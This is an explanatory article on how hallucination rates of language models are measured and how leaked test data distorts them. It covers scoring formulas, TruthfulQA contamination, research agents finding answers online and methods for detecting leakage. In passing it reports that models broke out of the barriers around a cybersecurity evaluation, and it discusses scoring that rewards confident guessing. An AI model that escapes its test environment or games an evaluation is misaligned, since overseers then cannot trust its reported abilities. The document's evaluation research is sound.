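# Leaked test data and the shortage of expert-written tests in measuring how often language models hallucinate

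## What a hallucination test measures

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it reply to questions. Some replies contain a hallucination, which is a statement presented as fact but not supported by the text the model learned from or any text the user supplied. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three tries it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

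A hallucination test measures how often a model hallucinates, usually as a percentage that people use to compare models. Two tests can give the same model very different percentages, even if neither contains a mistake, because their designers disagree about what counts as wrong and what to divide by.

### From answers to a rate

A hallucination test is made up of items, each consisting of a question and a reference answer, which the test's designers treat as correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of 6,000 questions from the company Artificial Analysis, includes an item that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A grader, usually a second language model but sometimes a person, compares each reply with the reference answer. It marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct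 and "28.0" as incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the grader marks the reply as an abstention, which is a separate category. The models being tested work from memory, without search tools or documents, and are told to answer only when confident.

A long reply can contain both true and false claims, so *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, uses a model to split each long reply into separate claims before checking them. For example, one sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag becomes three claims: that the flag has a chrysanthemum, that its background is white, and that it is square.

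After the grading only a few counts remain, and the rate comes from those.

### Wrong compared with what

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning more than once. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers working on summaries then distinguished intrinsic hallucinations, which contradicted the source document, from extrinsic ones, which added something the document could neither confirm nor refute and which might well be true. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) still uses both terms this way.

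The older definition of "extrinsic" hallucination requires a source document, which a chatbot doesn't have when it answers a question with no accompanying text. Bang and colleagues therefore redefine extrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and intrinsic hallucinations as output inconsistent with the input text. They treat factuality, whether a statement is true of the world, separately.

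Bang and colleagues give an example about the Summer Olympics, set when the latest Games were those held in Paris in 2024. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 says that the latest Games took place in Tokyo in 2021. This answer is false but consistent with the training data, so they count it as a failure of factuality, not a hallucination. If a model answers "Cape Town", a city that has never hosted the Games, that is an extrinsic hallucination. In the intrinsic case, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. Answering "Paris" is then a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though it is true.

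Distinguishing hallucination from factuality is useful partly for practical reasons. Abstaining more often reduces hallucination without adding knowledge, whereas giving a model access to newer documents improves factuality. Who decides what is true of the world can also be controversial, whereas testers can in principle check whether a reply is consistent with a body of text. In practice this is harder, because training data varies from model to model and testers rarely have all of it. HalluLens uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, on the assumption that nearly every advanced model has trained on it. A reply that contradicts Wikipedia but agrees with another page in the training data is not a hallucination under the HalluLens definition, but it would probably count as one in the score.

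Many other authors do not make the distinction. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper by Kalai and colleagues, uses the word for any plausible but false statement. *HAD* (2025), a paper on detecting hallucinations, applies it to credible output that is either factually incorrect or unfaithful to the supplied context. The Tokyo answer is a hallucination by either definition. Jackson and colleagues also check answers against authoritative publications, which they name as a difference from HalluLens. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) does adopt the HalluLens split, because the choice of definition shapes what a test measures.

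Liu and colleagues try to fold all of this into one definition. A test's designers should specify a reference world $W$ (a document, a database, the real world), which part of it the model can see, and a policy $P$ for which source wins when two conflict. Let $C(y)$ be the claims in a reply $y$ to an input $x$, and let $T_{W,P}(x,c)$ label each claim $c$ true, false or unknown. The reply hallucinates if and only if

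$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \text{ such that } T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

They show why the specification matters with a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. A model is asked where Holmes lives and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summaries might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might disagree. The formula doesn't settle who is right, but it requires both to state which reference they used.

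How much the disagreement between the definitions changes a score depends on the test questions. A wrong figure for coal coke contradicts the facts and, most likely, the training data too. The definitions give different results where training text is mistaken or outdated. Outdated text was rarely an issue in the original AA-Omniscience, where fewer than 2% of questions had answers that first became public in 2025, the year of its release.

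### Wrong out of how many

The choice of denominator makes a larger difference. Let $c$ be the number of correct answers, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect, and $a$ abstentions. Bang and colleagues divide the wrong answers by the questions that the model tried to answer. They have no "partly correct" grade, and they count answers that the grader cannot verify as wrong, so

$$\text{wrong-among-attempts rate} = \frac{i}{c+i}.$$

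Jackson and colleagues divide by everything the model did not answer fully correctly, abstentions included:

$$\text{wrong-when-not-correct rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

Both teams call their figure the "hallucination rate". Jackson and colleagues add a single score, the Omniscience Index, which runs from −100 to 100 and which Artificial Analysis now publishes under the name Net Score:

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

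If a model is asked 100 questions and gets 40 right, gets 30 wrong and abstains on 30, its wrong-among-attempts rate is 30/70, or 43%. Its wrong-when-not-correct rate is 30/60, or 50%, and its index is 40 − 30, or 10. OpenAI's article uses wrong answers as a share of all questions, which here is 30%.

The wrong-among-attempts rate estimates the chance that an answer the model gives is false. The wrong-when-not-correct rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it doesn't answer correctly. Confusing the two can be badly misleading, because a model that gets 95 questions right, 5 wrong and never abstains has a rate of 5% on the first measure and 100% on the second.

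Something close to this happens with real models. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and a wrong-when-not-correct rate of 26%, while GPT-5 at its high setting had 39% and 81%. GPT-5's wrong-when-not-correct rate was thus about three times Haiku's. Leaving partly correct answers aside, these figures imply that Haiku gave about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions and GPT-5 about 49. That is 58% of Haiku's attempts and 56% of GPT-5's, so an answer from either model was about equally likely to be false.

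The current leader shows the same gap. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from Artificial Analysis, gives Claude Fable 5.2 a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so about 12 answers in 100 were wrong. Those wrong answers make up about 13% of the questions it attempted and more than half of the questions it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest wrong-when-not-correct rate, at 4%, followed by LFM3-1.7B at 8%. Judging by its name, LFM3-1.7B has only 1.7 billion parameters, which is tiny by present standards, so its high rank probably comes more from frequent abstention than from wide knowledge.

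Abstaining can also make a model look better on the HalluLens rate. Among the 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested on short questions, Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest share of wrong answers among its attempts, 27%, but it declined to answer 57% of the questions. GPT-4o declined only 4% and was wrong in 45% of its attempts, but it answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with Llama's 32%. Bang and colleagues therefore also report how often each model declines and how often it is right. The index has a weakness too, because a model that abstained from every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 in 2025.

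### Why accuracy alone rewards guessing

Most tests of language models report accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, but no hallucination rate. Kalai and colleagues mainly argue that this way of scoring helps hallucination persist.

The same reasoning applies to a student taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If the chance of being right is $q$, a guess earns $q$ points on average and a blank earns nothing, so guessing is better whenever $q$ is above zero. Even a birthday guessed at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that under any right-or-wrong grading that gives no credit for abstaining, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. A model that signals its uncertainty and never hallucinates will therefore score below an otherwise similar model that always guesses.

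If the model in the 100-question example had guessed on the 30 questions where it abstained and got three right, its accuracy would have risen from 40% to 43%, but every other measure would have got worse. OpenAI's article reports the same pattern in two real models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table gives each model's counts per 100 questions and the rates calculated from them.

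| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts | Wrong when not correct | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-question example | 40 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 50% | 10 |
| Same model, always guessing | 43 | 57 | 0 | 57% | 100% | −14 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54% | 33% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76% | 99% | −51 |

On accuracy alone the older o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, with nearly three times as many wrong answers.

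Kalai and colleagues think that even better models will still sometimes need to guess, because some questions have no findable answer and training leaves gaps of its own. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, their theory predicts that a model that has completed only the first stage of training will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. But developers choose models and methods by their test scores, and of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

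We can show by arithmetic that guessing raises a model's expected score under such scoring, but it is harder to establish that this is why hallucination persists. The best evidence so far comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which tested a simple remedy on four leading models, having them generate two answers and abstain if the two disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy. A developer who watched only accuracy would have had a reason to reject the remedy, though the experiment does not show how often developers have done so.

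Their proposed cure is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$, a guess with chance $q$ of being right earns on average

$$q-(1-q)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive exactly when $q>t$. With $t=0.5$ the penalty is 1 point, the same as in the Omniscience Index, so the index rewards a guess only when the model is more likely right than wrong. With $t=0.9$ the penalty is 9. A hospital might want the second and a pub quiz the first, which is why they would have the threshold written out. The original AA-Omniscience instructions told models that abstaining was better than being wrong, without saying by how much.

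Kalai and colleagues also want such scoring in the mainstream tests, because separate hallucination tests rarely influence the main rankings. Artificial Analysis' overall ranking of models now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low wrong-when-not-correct rate, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

### What a trustworthy rate needs

Even a sensible formula gives a wrong rate if the counts that go into it are wrong, and the counts depend on the questions and the grader. The questions have to be new to the model. When test questions and their answers appear in a model's training text, researchers call it leakage. Suppose this had happened with ten of the questions that the 100-question model got wrong. It would now get 50 right and 20 wrong, and its wrong-among-attempts rate would drop from 43% to 29% with no gain in reliability on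 anything else.

The reference answers also have to be correct. If five were wrong, and each caused a correct answer to be marked wrong, the same rate would rise to 50%.

The questions also have to resemble the ones people will ask, because a hallucination rate is an average over a particular mix of questions. For its 2026 version, Artificial Analysis removed the questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell even though the models had not changed. In HalluLens, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet were wrong more often on obscure topics. When a nurse asks about drug doses, a model could hallucinate much more or less often than its published rate.

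Last, the grader has to be reliable. If it counts a vague wrong answer as an abstention, the measured hallucination rate falls, and if it rejects a right answer because of unusual wording, the rate rises. Kalai and colleagues point out that a language model acting as grader may occasionally mark a confident bluff as correct, which further favors guessing.

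## How test answers leak and what leakage does to a hallucination rate

Leakage usually starts when someone puts a test online and a web crawler collects it for a training set, and the usual remedy is to keep the questions private. But the term also covers answers that reach a model in other ways. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) count five routes and argue that keeping a test private closes only one.

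Leaks can be sorted into five routes by when the information reaches the model and what it is about. In the first four, the model learns the information in training, and it concerns the test item itself, the document from which someone wrote the item, the event that later settled the answer, or just the general kind of question. In the fifth, the information reaches the model while it is taking the test. The routes are in this order because each one stays open after the remedy for the previous one is applied.

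### Five routes

The item itself leaks when its question and answer end up in training text, whether word for word, translated or rephrased. Filters that look for matching runs of words miss the rephrased copies, which can be enough to raise a model's scores. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model, with 13 billion parameters, matched GPT-4's scores after training on rephrased test questions. Keeping the test private prevents this, but it is hard to do because running a test on a company's model means sending the company the questions. Angulo and colleagues also cite an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets by testing closed models through web interfaces.

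Even if a test question stays private, a model may have trained on the document it was based on. Suppose a hospital writes a private test in clinical genomics from published case reports. Web crawls contain those reports, so a model can recall the link between a patient's symptoms and a gene without reasoning about the case. Keeping the test secret doesn't prevent this, because the answers were public before the test existed. The problem is common in medicine, law and cybersecurity, where experts usually have to document an answer publicly before anyone can use it as a reference. The remedy is to track where the evidence came from and to write questions whose answers no single document states.

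That remedy fails when the answer became known only after the sources were published. A question might ask a model to predict from older studies which gene causes a disease. If someone has since found the gene and the model's training data includes the discovery, the model can recall the answer instead of predicting it. A check on the sources would miss this, because the older studies don't contain the answer. Testers therefore have to ask about things that were still unresolved at the training cutoff. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) did this with 42 checkable questions about a Middle East conflict that began after the tested models' cutoffs. At each of 11 points in the conflict, the models received only the news available by then. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a good substitute, because instructions to "pretend not to know" an outcome do not reliably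 reproduce ignorance, according to work the paper cites.

A question written after the training cutoff can still follow a familiar pattern. Models that do well on newly written arithmetic word problems often fail when researchers change the names and numbers or add an irrelevant clause. No answer has leaked, but the model succeeded on the original problems by recognising the template. Angulo and colleagues say that this changes what the score measures, whereas leakage through the item, its source or its outcome inflates the score. They recommend varying the questions in ways that shouldn't matter and reporting the difference in scores. The equivalent in a hallucination test would be a model that has learned to abstain whenever a name looks made up, without getting any better at identifying which questions it can answer correctly.

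Finally, a model can find the answer during the test, whatever precautions were taken with the training data or the questions. The answer may be in a file left in the testing environment or on a web page that the model can search. In the extreme case, the model breaks through the barriers around the test, as models did during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026. Testers can clean the environment and cut off the network, but Angulo and colleagues know of no control that prevents a break-in, only monitoring from outside. Whether an answer leaks this way depends on the individual run, so a test's publishers can't rule it out for everyone who uses the test. Tests that give models no tools, such as AA-Omniscience, largely avoid the problem.

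### What leakage does to the rates

The model in the earlier example got 40 of 100 questions right, got 30 wrong and abstained on 30. If a random 20 questions leak and the model then answers all 20 correctly, its counts become, on average, 52 right, 24 wrong and 24 abstained. Without the leak, it would on average have got 8 of those 20 right, got 6 wrong and abstained on 6. The index rises from 10 to 28 and the wrong-among-attempts rate falls from 43% to 32%, but the wrong-when-not-correct rate stays at 50%.

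The last figure stays put because random leakage removes wrong answers and abstentions in the same proportion. If a share $\lambda$ of the questions leaks, the new counts are

$$c' = c+\lambda(i+a),\qquad i'=(1-\lambda)\,i,\qquad a'=(1-\lambda)\,a,$$

with partly correct answers left out for simplicity. The factor $(1-\lambda)$ cancels in the wrong-when-not-correct rate but not in the wrong-among-attempts rate:

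$$\frac{i'}{i'+a'}=\frac{i}{i+a},\qquad \frac{i'}{c'+i'}=\frac{(1-\lambda)\,i}{c+i+\lambda a}.$$

This calculation assumes that questions leak regardless of how the model would have answered them, that the model gets every leaked question right, and that its behavior on the other 80 questions doesn't change. The table drops only the first assumption.

| Which questions leak | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among attempts | Wrong when not correct | Index |
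|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 50% | 10 |
| 20 at random | 52 | 24 | 24 | 32% | 50% | 28 |
| 20 it would have got wrong | 60 | 10 | 30 | 14% | 25% | 50 |
| 20 it would have abstained on | 60 | 30 | 10 | 33% | 75% | 30 |
| 20 it would have got right | 40 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 50% | 10 |

The same number of leaked questions can thus cut the wrong-among-attempts rate by two-thirds or leave it unchanged. Leakage can also make a model look worse, because if the model would have abstained on the leaked questions, its wrong-when-not-correct rate rises to 75% even though it gives the same number of wrong answers as before.

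Deleting the leaked questions afterwards corrects the score only if they were a random sample. The model then gets 32 of the remaining 80 questions right, gets 24 wrong and abstains on 24, so the wrong-among-attempts rate is again 24 out of 56, or 43%. But if the model would have got all 20 leaked questions wrong without the leak, the remaining 80 are easier than the original test, and the rate on them is 10 out of 50, or 20%.

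Some evidence suggests that leakage raises scores more on hard test items than on easy ones. *BenchChecker* (2026) compared scores with and without the leaked items on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models repair bugs in real software. For all of the top ten entries, removing those items lowered the success rate by more than 20% on bugs rated at one to four hours of work, and by less than 10% on bugs rated at under an hour. Recalling facts is a different task, but if the same pattern holds there, leakage helps most on questions that a model would otherwise have got wrong or skipped.

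A model probably does not answer every leaked question correctly. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) trained an adapter, a small add-on to a model, on data that overlapped with the test TruthfulQA by 5%, 15% or 27%. The share of answers that were both true and informative was 61.0%, 60.5% and 59.5%, respectively. The drop amounts to three answers out of 200, so the extra exposure brought no visible gain. But *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) found that a single copy of a mathematics test in the training text made small models, with at most 344 million parameters, predict that test better than any amount of clean text would have. Predicting the text of a solution is easier than producing a correct one, however. If the model in the example learned only half of its 20 leaked answers, with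 the rest unaffected, its wrong-among-attempts rate would be 37% and its index 19.

The effect of leakage also seems to depend on model size. Angulo and colleagues cite a study of machine translation in which leakage inflated scores about 2.5 times as much in a model with 8 billion parameters as in one with 1 billion. So comparing the scores of two models of different sizes may not be fair, even if both have seen the same leaked test.

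### When a model should have seen the answer

Angulo and colleagues count exposure to test data as contamination only when it lets a model reach its score without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Some hallucination tests are meant to measure how well a model recalls its training data, so exposure is not always a fault.

HalluLens has parts of both kinds. One part has 5,000 short questions generated from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. It measures whether a model can accurately recall text it was trained on, so the source documents have to be in the training data. In a genomics test meant to measure reasoning, the same exposure would be leakage. The questions must still be new, because a model that had memorised 5,000 answers would be no more reliable about the rest of Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for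 each evaluation.

Another part of HalluLens contains questions about things that do not exist, including an animal called *Penapis lusitanica*, and measures how often a model describes them anyway. This works only if the names are absent from the model's training data. A model trained on the list could learn to abstain on those names but still invent details about other animals it had not seen in training. The test could also overstate a model's hallucination rate by penalising it for repeating what it had learned from web pages that describe the invented animal as real.

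Anyone using a test that mixes answerable and unanswerable questions needs to know which questions a model has seen, and that is hard to find out. *Know2Guess* (2026), a test of when models answer and when they abstain, rates the leak risk of its public items by their phrasing, how well known the subject is and how stereotyped the answer is. Of 867 test items, it rates 531 as high risk, 142 as medium and 194 as low. These ratings are informed guesses, and *Know2Guess* states that they cannot prove that a model trained on a given item.

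### TruthfulQA

The best-documented case of leakage in this area is TruthfulQA, a 2021 test with 817 questions about common misconceptions, designed to test whether models repeat falsehoods they picked up from people. Many papers treat it as a hallucination test, but Bang and colleagues classify it as a test of factuality because the myths come from the training text.

People have found TruthfulQA questions in training data. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, the user natolambert reported that a popular training set called UltraFeedback contained them and that the model Zephyr-7b-beta had trained on it. The post appeared on the discussion page of a leaderboard at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. A later post, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, added a second training set, Nectar. It warned that many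 of the high-scoring models with 7 billion parameters were affected, some only because their makers had merged them from other models that had used the data. Both posts report that the questions leaked, but they don't establish that the reference answers did too.

In *Benchmark Inflation*, Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024) measured how much exposure to a test raises a model's score. They wrote a new set of questions to match TruthfulQA's Misconceptions category, without help from any language model. The two sets were hard to tell apart. Models older than TruthfulQA scored about the same on both, and people who saw two original questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. A model unaffected by TruthfulQA's publication should therefore have scored about equally on the two sets, but some of the 20 models tested did better on the original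 by as much as 16 percentage points. The gap was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B. Because the models had to choose from a list of answers, every extra right answer meant one fewer wrong answer, so GPT-4's error rate was about 11 points lower on the original questions than on the new ones.

These gaps reflect every effect of the test having been public, including developers choosing training methods because they raised the TruthfulQA score. Researchers had earlier tested for memorisation more directly by hiding one of the wrong answers in TruthfulQA entries and asking models to fill it in. GPT-3.5 reproduced the exact wording 10% of the time, GPT-4 12% and Mistral 7B 15%, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the test. Mistral reproduced the most answers and had the smallest gap, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

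Bang and colleagues also call TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that scores are now too close to the maximum to separate good models from better ones, and they blame its inclusion in training data. I find the evidence for this weaker, partly because the test exists in several versions.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *TruthfulQA-MC*, a database entry on the original multiple-choice version, lists that version as not saturated for 150 older models. On the version where models write their own answers, GPT-4.1 got 76% right in 2026 tests and some small models got under 20%. On the newest version, which has two answer choices, recent models come close to the human score.

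The reference answers are a separate problem. Bang and colleagues examined the questions that Llama 3.1 405B was marked wrong on and found more than 200, about a quarter of the test, where the model could have been right. Much of this came from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities that a model assigns to the listed answers and so favors answers written in the model's own style. But some reference answers are themselves doubtful. One states that there is no strong scientific evidence that kindergarten is crucial to children's development, which published studies dispute. Another states that recreational cannabis is illegal in every Asian country, but the question did not mention recreational use, and Thailand decriminalised the drug for a time after the test came out.

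One of TruthfulQA's creators replied to other critics under the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, acknowledging mistakes but saying that almost all such tests have them and that the critics had pointed to only one disputed label. Mistakes like these do more damage once a test has leaked. A model that has memorised the test's answer about cannabis gets credit even if that answer is wrong under current Thai law, while a model that answers from current knowledge may lose a point for being right.

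The wording of TruthfulQA's answers also often reveals which ones are true. Its creators released a two-answer version in 2025 because test-taking tricks could beat the older multiple-choice format. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, then tested the new version by training a simple statistical classifier on six surface features of each answer, such as its length, hedging and number of negations. Without seeing the questions, the classifier identified true answers with 69% accuracy, where chance is 50%. The main reason, according to a web summary of the paper, is that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

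Other hallucination tests are worse in this respect. In HaluEval QA, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so length alone identifies most of them. Namjoo and colleagues also found stronger cues in MedHallu, a medical test, than in TruthfulQA.

Language models don't necessarily exploit these cues, even though a classifier can. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, reports that models scored similarly on the old and new formats, which suggests that they were not making much use of the cues in the old one. When Namjoo and colleagues removed the most revealing pairs, keeping 476 of 790, the ranking of 14 models stayed nearly the same. The risk is greater for a model trained on such answers, because it could learn the cues instead of the facts.

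### Rewording the questions

If a model does well because it remembers a question, it should do worse when the question is reworded. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested this with 100 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They had GPT-4o write two new versions of each question, a paraphrase and an indirect version that described a property or event instead of naming what the question was about. Six models averaged 61.5% accuracy on the original questions, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions.

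Qwen3-235B fell from 83% to 69% on the indirect versions, and Llama-3.3-70B fell from 77% to 63%. However, GPT-4o improved from 59% to 68% on the paraphrases, which it had written itself. Losses were largest in law and ethics, at about 20 points each.

This is suggestive but weak evidence of leakage. Each subject had only about 17 questions, so a loss of 20 points is three or four questions per model, and Reddy and Karmakar report no significance test. They also give inconsistent averages for accuracy on the original questions, 61.5% when averaged over models and 66.0% when averaged over subjects. DeepSeek-R1 scored 29% on the original questions, barely above guessing, probably because of a fault in how they collected its answers. And an indirect question takes an extra step, so a model could do worse on it without having seen the original.

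*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found smaller changes in a larger experiment, which gave 13 models paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA, SimpleQA and two mathematics tests. A language model wrote the paraphrases, two automatic checks removed any that had changed the meaning, and people confirmed 92% to 98% of a sample. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 percentage points. GPT-4.1 fell from 76.3% to 73.7% on TruthfulQA and from 38.3% to 37.4% on SimpleQA, while a few smaller models improved on TruthfulQA.

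Individual answers were much less stable than the averages. For GPT-3.5 on SimpleQA, the grade on the original wording differed from the most common grade on the paraphrases for 22% of questions, but accuracy changed by only about 2 points because many of the changes cancelled out. Faghih and colleagues take this as a sign that models often hold knowledge they retrieve only under some wordings. So a model can answer the original question correctly and the reworded one incorrectly for reasons unrelated to leakage. A small drop in accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, because a model that learned a fact from a leaked question may be able to use it however the question is worded.

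### Looking up the answers

Leakage during a test is easier to observe because the searches leave a record. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, programs in which a language model repeatedly searches the web and reads pages before it answers. They ran the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical tests and sorted what it found into three levels of severity. The mildest was a search result linking to a site associated with the test, the next was a page containing the question or its context but no answer, and the most serious was a page containing both the question and its answer.

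Only the last level clearly helped. On MedMCQA, a test drawn from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent came across answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its accuracy on these was 19% when it found an answer and 79% one step later. The 19% is artificially low because Wang and colleagues counted the agent as wrong whenever it had not yet proposed an answer. Pages that gave only the question had mixed effects, and links alone did not consistently help.

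The agent found the answers to a quarter of the questions, but this raised its final score by much less. Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflated scores by up to 4% across the six tests. On MedMCQA the agent scored 87% overall, and their figures imply about 85% on the questions whose answers it did not find. It would presumably have got many of the leaked questions right anyway, as in the last row of the leakage table.

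In a more extreme case, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a test based on the US medical licensing exam. But it scored 97% without web search and 99% with it, so the leaked pages can't have added much. MedQA has been public since 2021, so leakage through training may have raised the 97% score, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

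Answers can still leak when the search is restricted to reputable sources. Valyu, an agent that appears to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the MedQA answers. But its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

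## Detecting and preventing leakage

When a model looks up an answer during a test, the tester can read the record of its searches, but outsiders have to infer leakage in training because it leaves no record they can see. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) sorts detection methods by what the tester needs: the training data, the probabilities the model assigns to words, or only the model's answers. Developers have all three for their own models, but outsiders who test a closed model, whose developer publishes neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), often have only the answers.

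### Searching the training data

The most common way to detect leakage is to search the training text for the test questions. A program flags a question if a long enough run of its words or characters also appears there. OpenAI counted a shared run of 13 words as leakage for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4, according to *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023).

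The method is fast, but it can produce false matches and miss real ones. It can match two different questions about group theory because both list the same options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). It can also miss an arithmetic problem about ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" if the training text has them "produce 16 eggs each day".

In the experiment mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions in MMLU, kept the rewordings that the overlap check did not flag, and trained Llama 2 13B on them. Its accuracy on the original questions rose from 54.8% to 85.9%. This shows that an overlap check can miss reworded questions that raise a score. However, the model went through the reworded test 16 times, probably far more exposure than an accidental leak would give, so the experiment doesn't show how much leakage usually inflates a score.

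One way to detect leakage, which requires access to the training data, is to find the training passages closest in meaning to each test question and then ask a strong language model whether any of them is the same question reworded. In widely used public training sets, this method found versions of 8% to 18% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test.

Even researchers who have the training data can't tell from overlap alone what a model has learned. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained on*, removed from the training data every sample that a model had completed word for word, then retrained the model from scratch. The retrained model could still complete some of them, partly because near-duplicates and short overlapping fragments remained. They conclude that no single length of word-for-word overlap can define whether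 a model has seen a text.

Outsiders can't run an overlap check on a closed model, but they can search the web for a question. Cheng and colleagues suggest that any question found online has probably been in training data, though finding it there shows only that it could have leaked.

### Marker strings

Some test authors put a canary string, a unique made-up code, in their files. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* that developers can then filter out any document containing the code from their training data. A model that can reproduce the code has almost certainly trained on a document that contained it, and anyone who can question the model can check for this.

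Filtering depends on the developer's cooperation. The LessWrong post *reasons to care about canary strings* reports that GPT-4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can all reproduce the canary string from BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests. It also reports that Google chooses not to filter by these strings and removes test questions by other methods.

Other tests and some blog posts have copied the BIG-bench string, so a model that reproduces it may never have seen a BIG-bench question. A question can also leak unnoticed if someone pastes it into a forum without the string.

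### Measuring how familiar a text is

Statistical tests use the model's own probabilities. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text with tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, the simplest test computes the average surprise, or loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

A low loss on a text means that the model predicted it well, perhaps because it had trained on it. A variant called Min-K% uses only the least probable tokens, on the theory that a text the model has trained on contains few very improbable ones. Researchers rate such tests by their AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen leaked question gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test.

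These tests often work poorly on modern models. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evaluations in which seen and unseen texts got scores too similar to separate. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites newer evidence that the signal may fade at the scale of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The threshold is also a problem because its calibration can change with the model family and with how a model splits text into tokens, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026). Outsiders often can't compute the loss for a closed model because many companies return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, or for none.

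Later training can hide a leak. After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on example answers, and many then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems correctly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten detectors on models trained this way in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on half the questions from six mathematics and science tests, along with worked solutions, which raised its average score by about 9 points compared with fine-tuning without the leaked material. After this fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, the three best detectors that used only the model's own probabilities had an average AUC of 0.73.

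Reinforcement learning on clean questions then cut this average to 0.58, but more than half of the unfair gain remained. The model scored 45.6%, against 40.5% for one trained only on clean data in both stages. Wang and colleagues trace the lower average to clipping, a common feature of reinforcement learning that limits how far an unusual attempt can change the model. With clipping, the model's confidence on clean questions moved closer to its confidence on leaked ones. The AUC of the loss test fell by 0.14 with clipping and by 0.02 without it.

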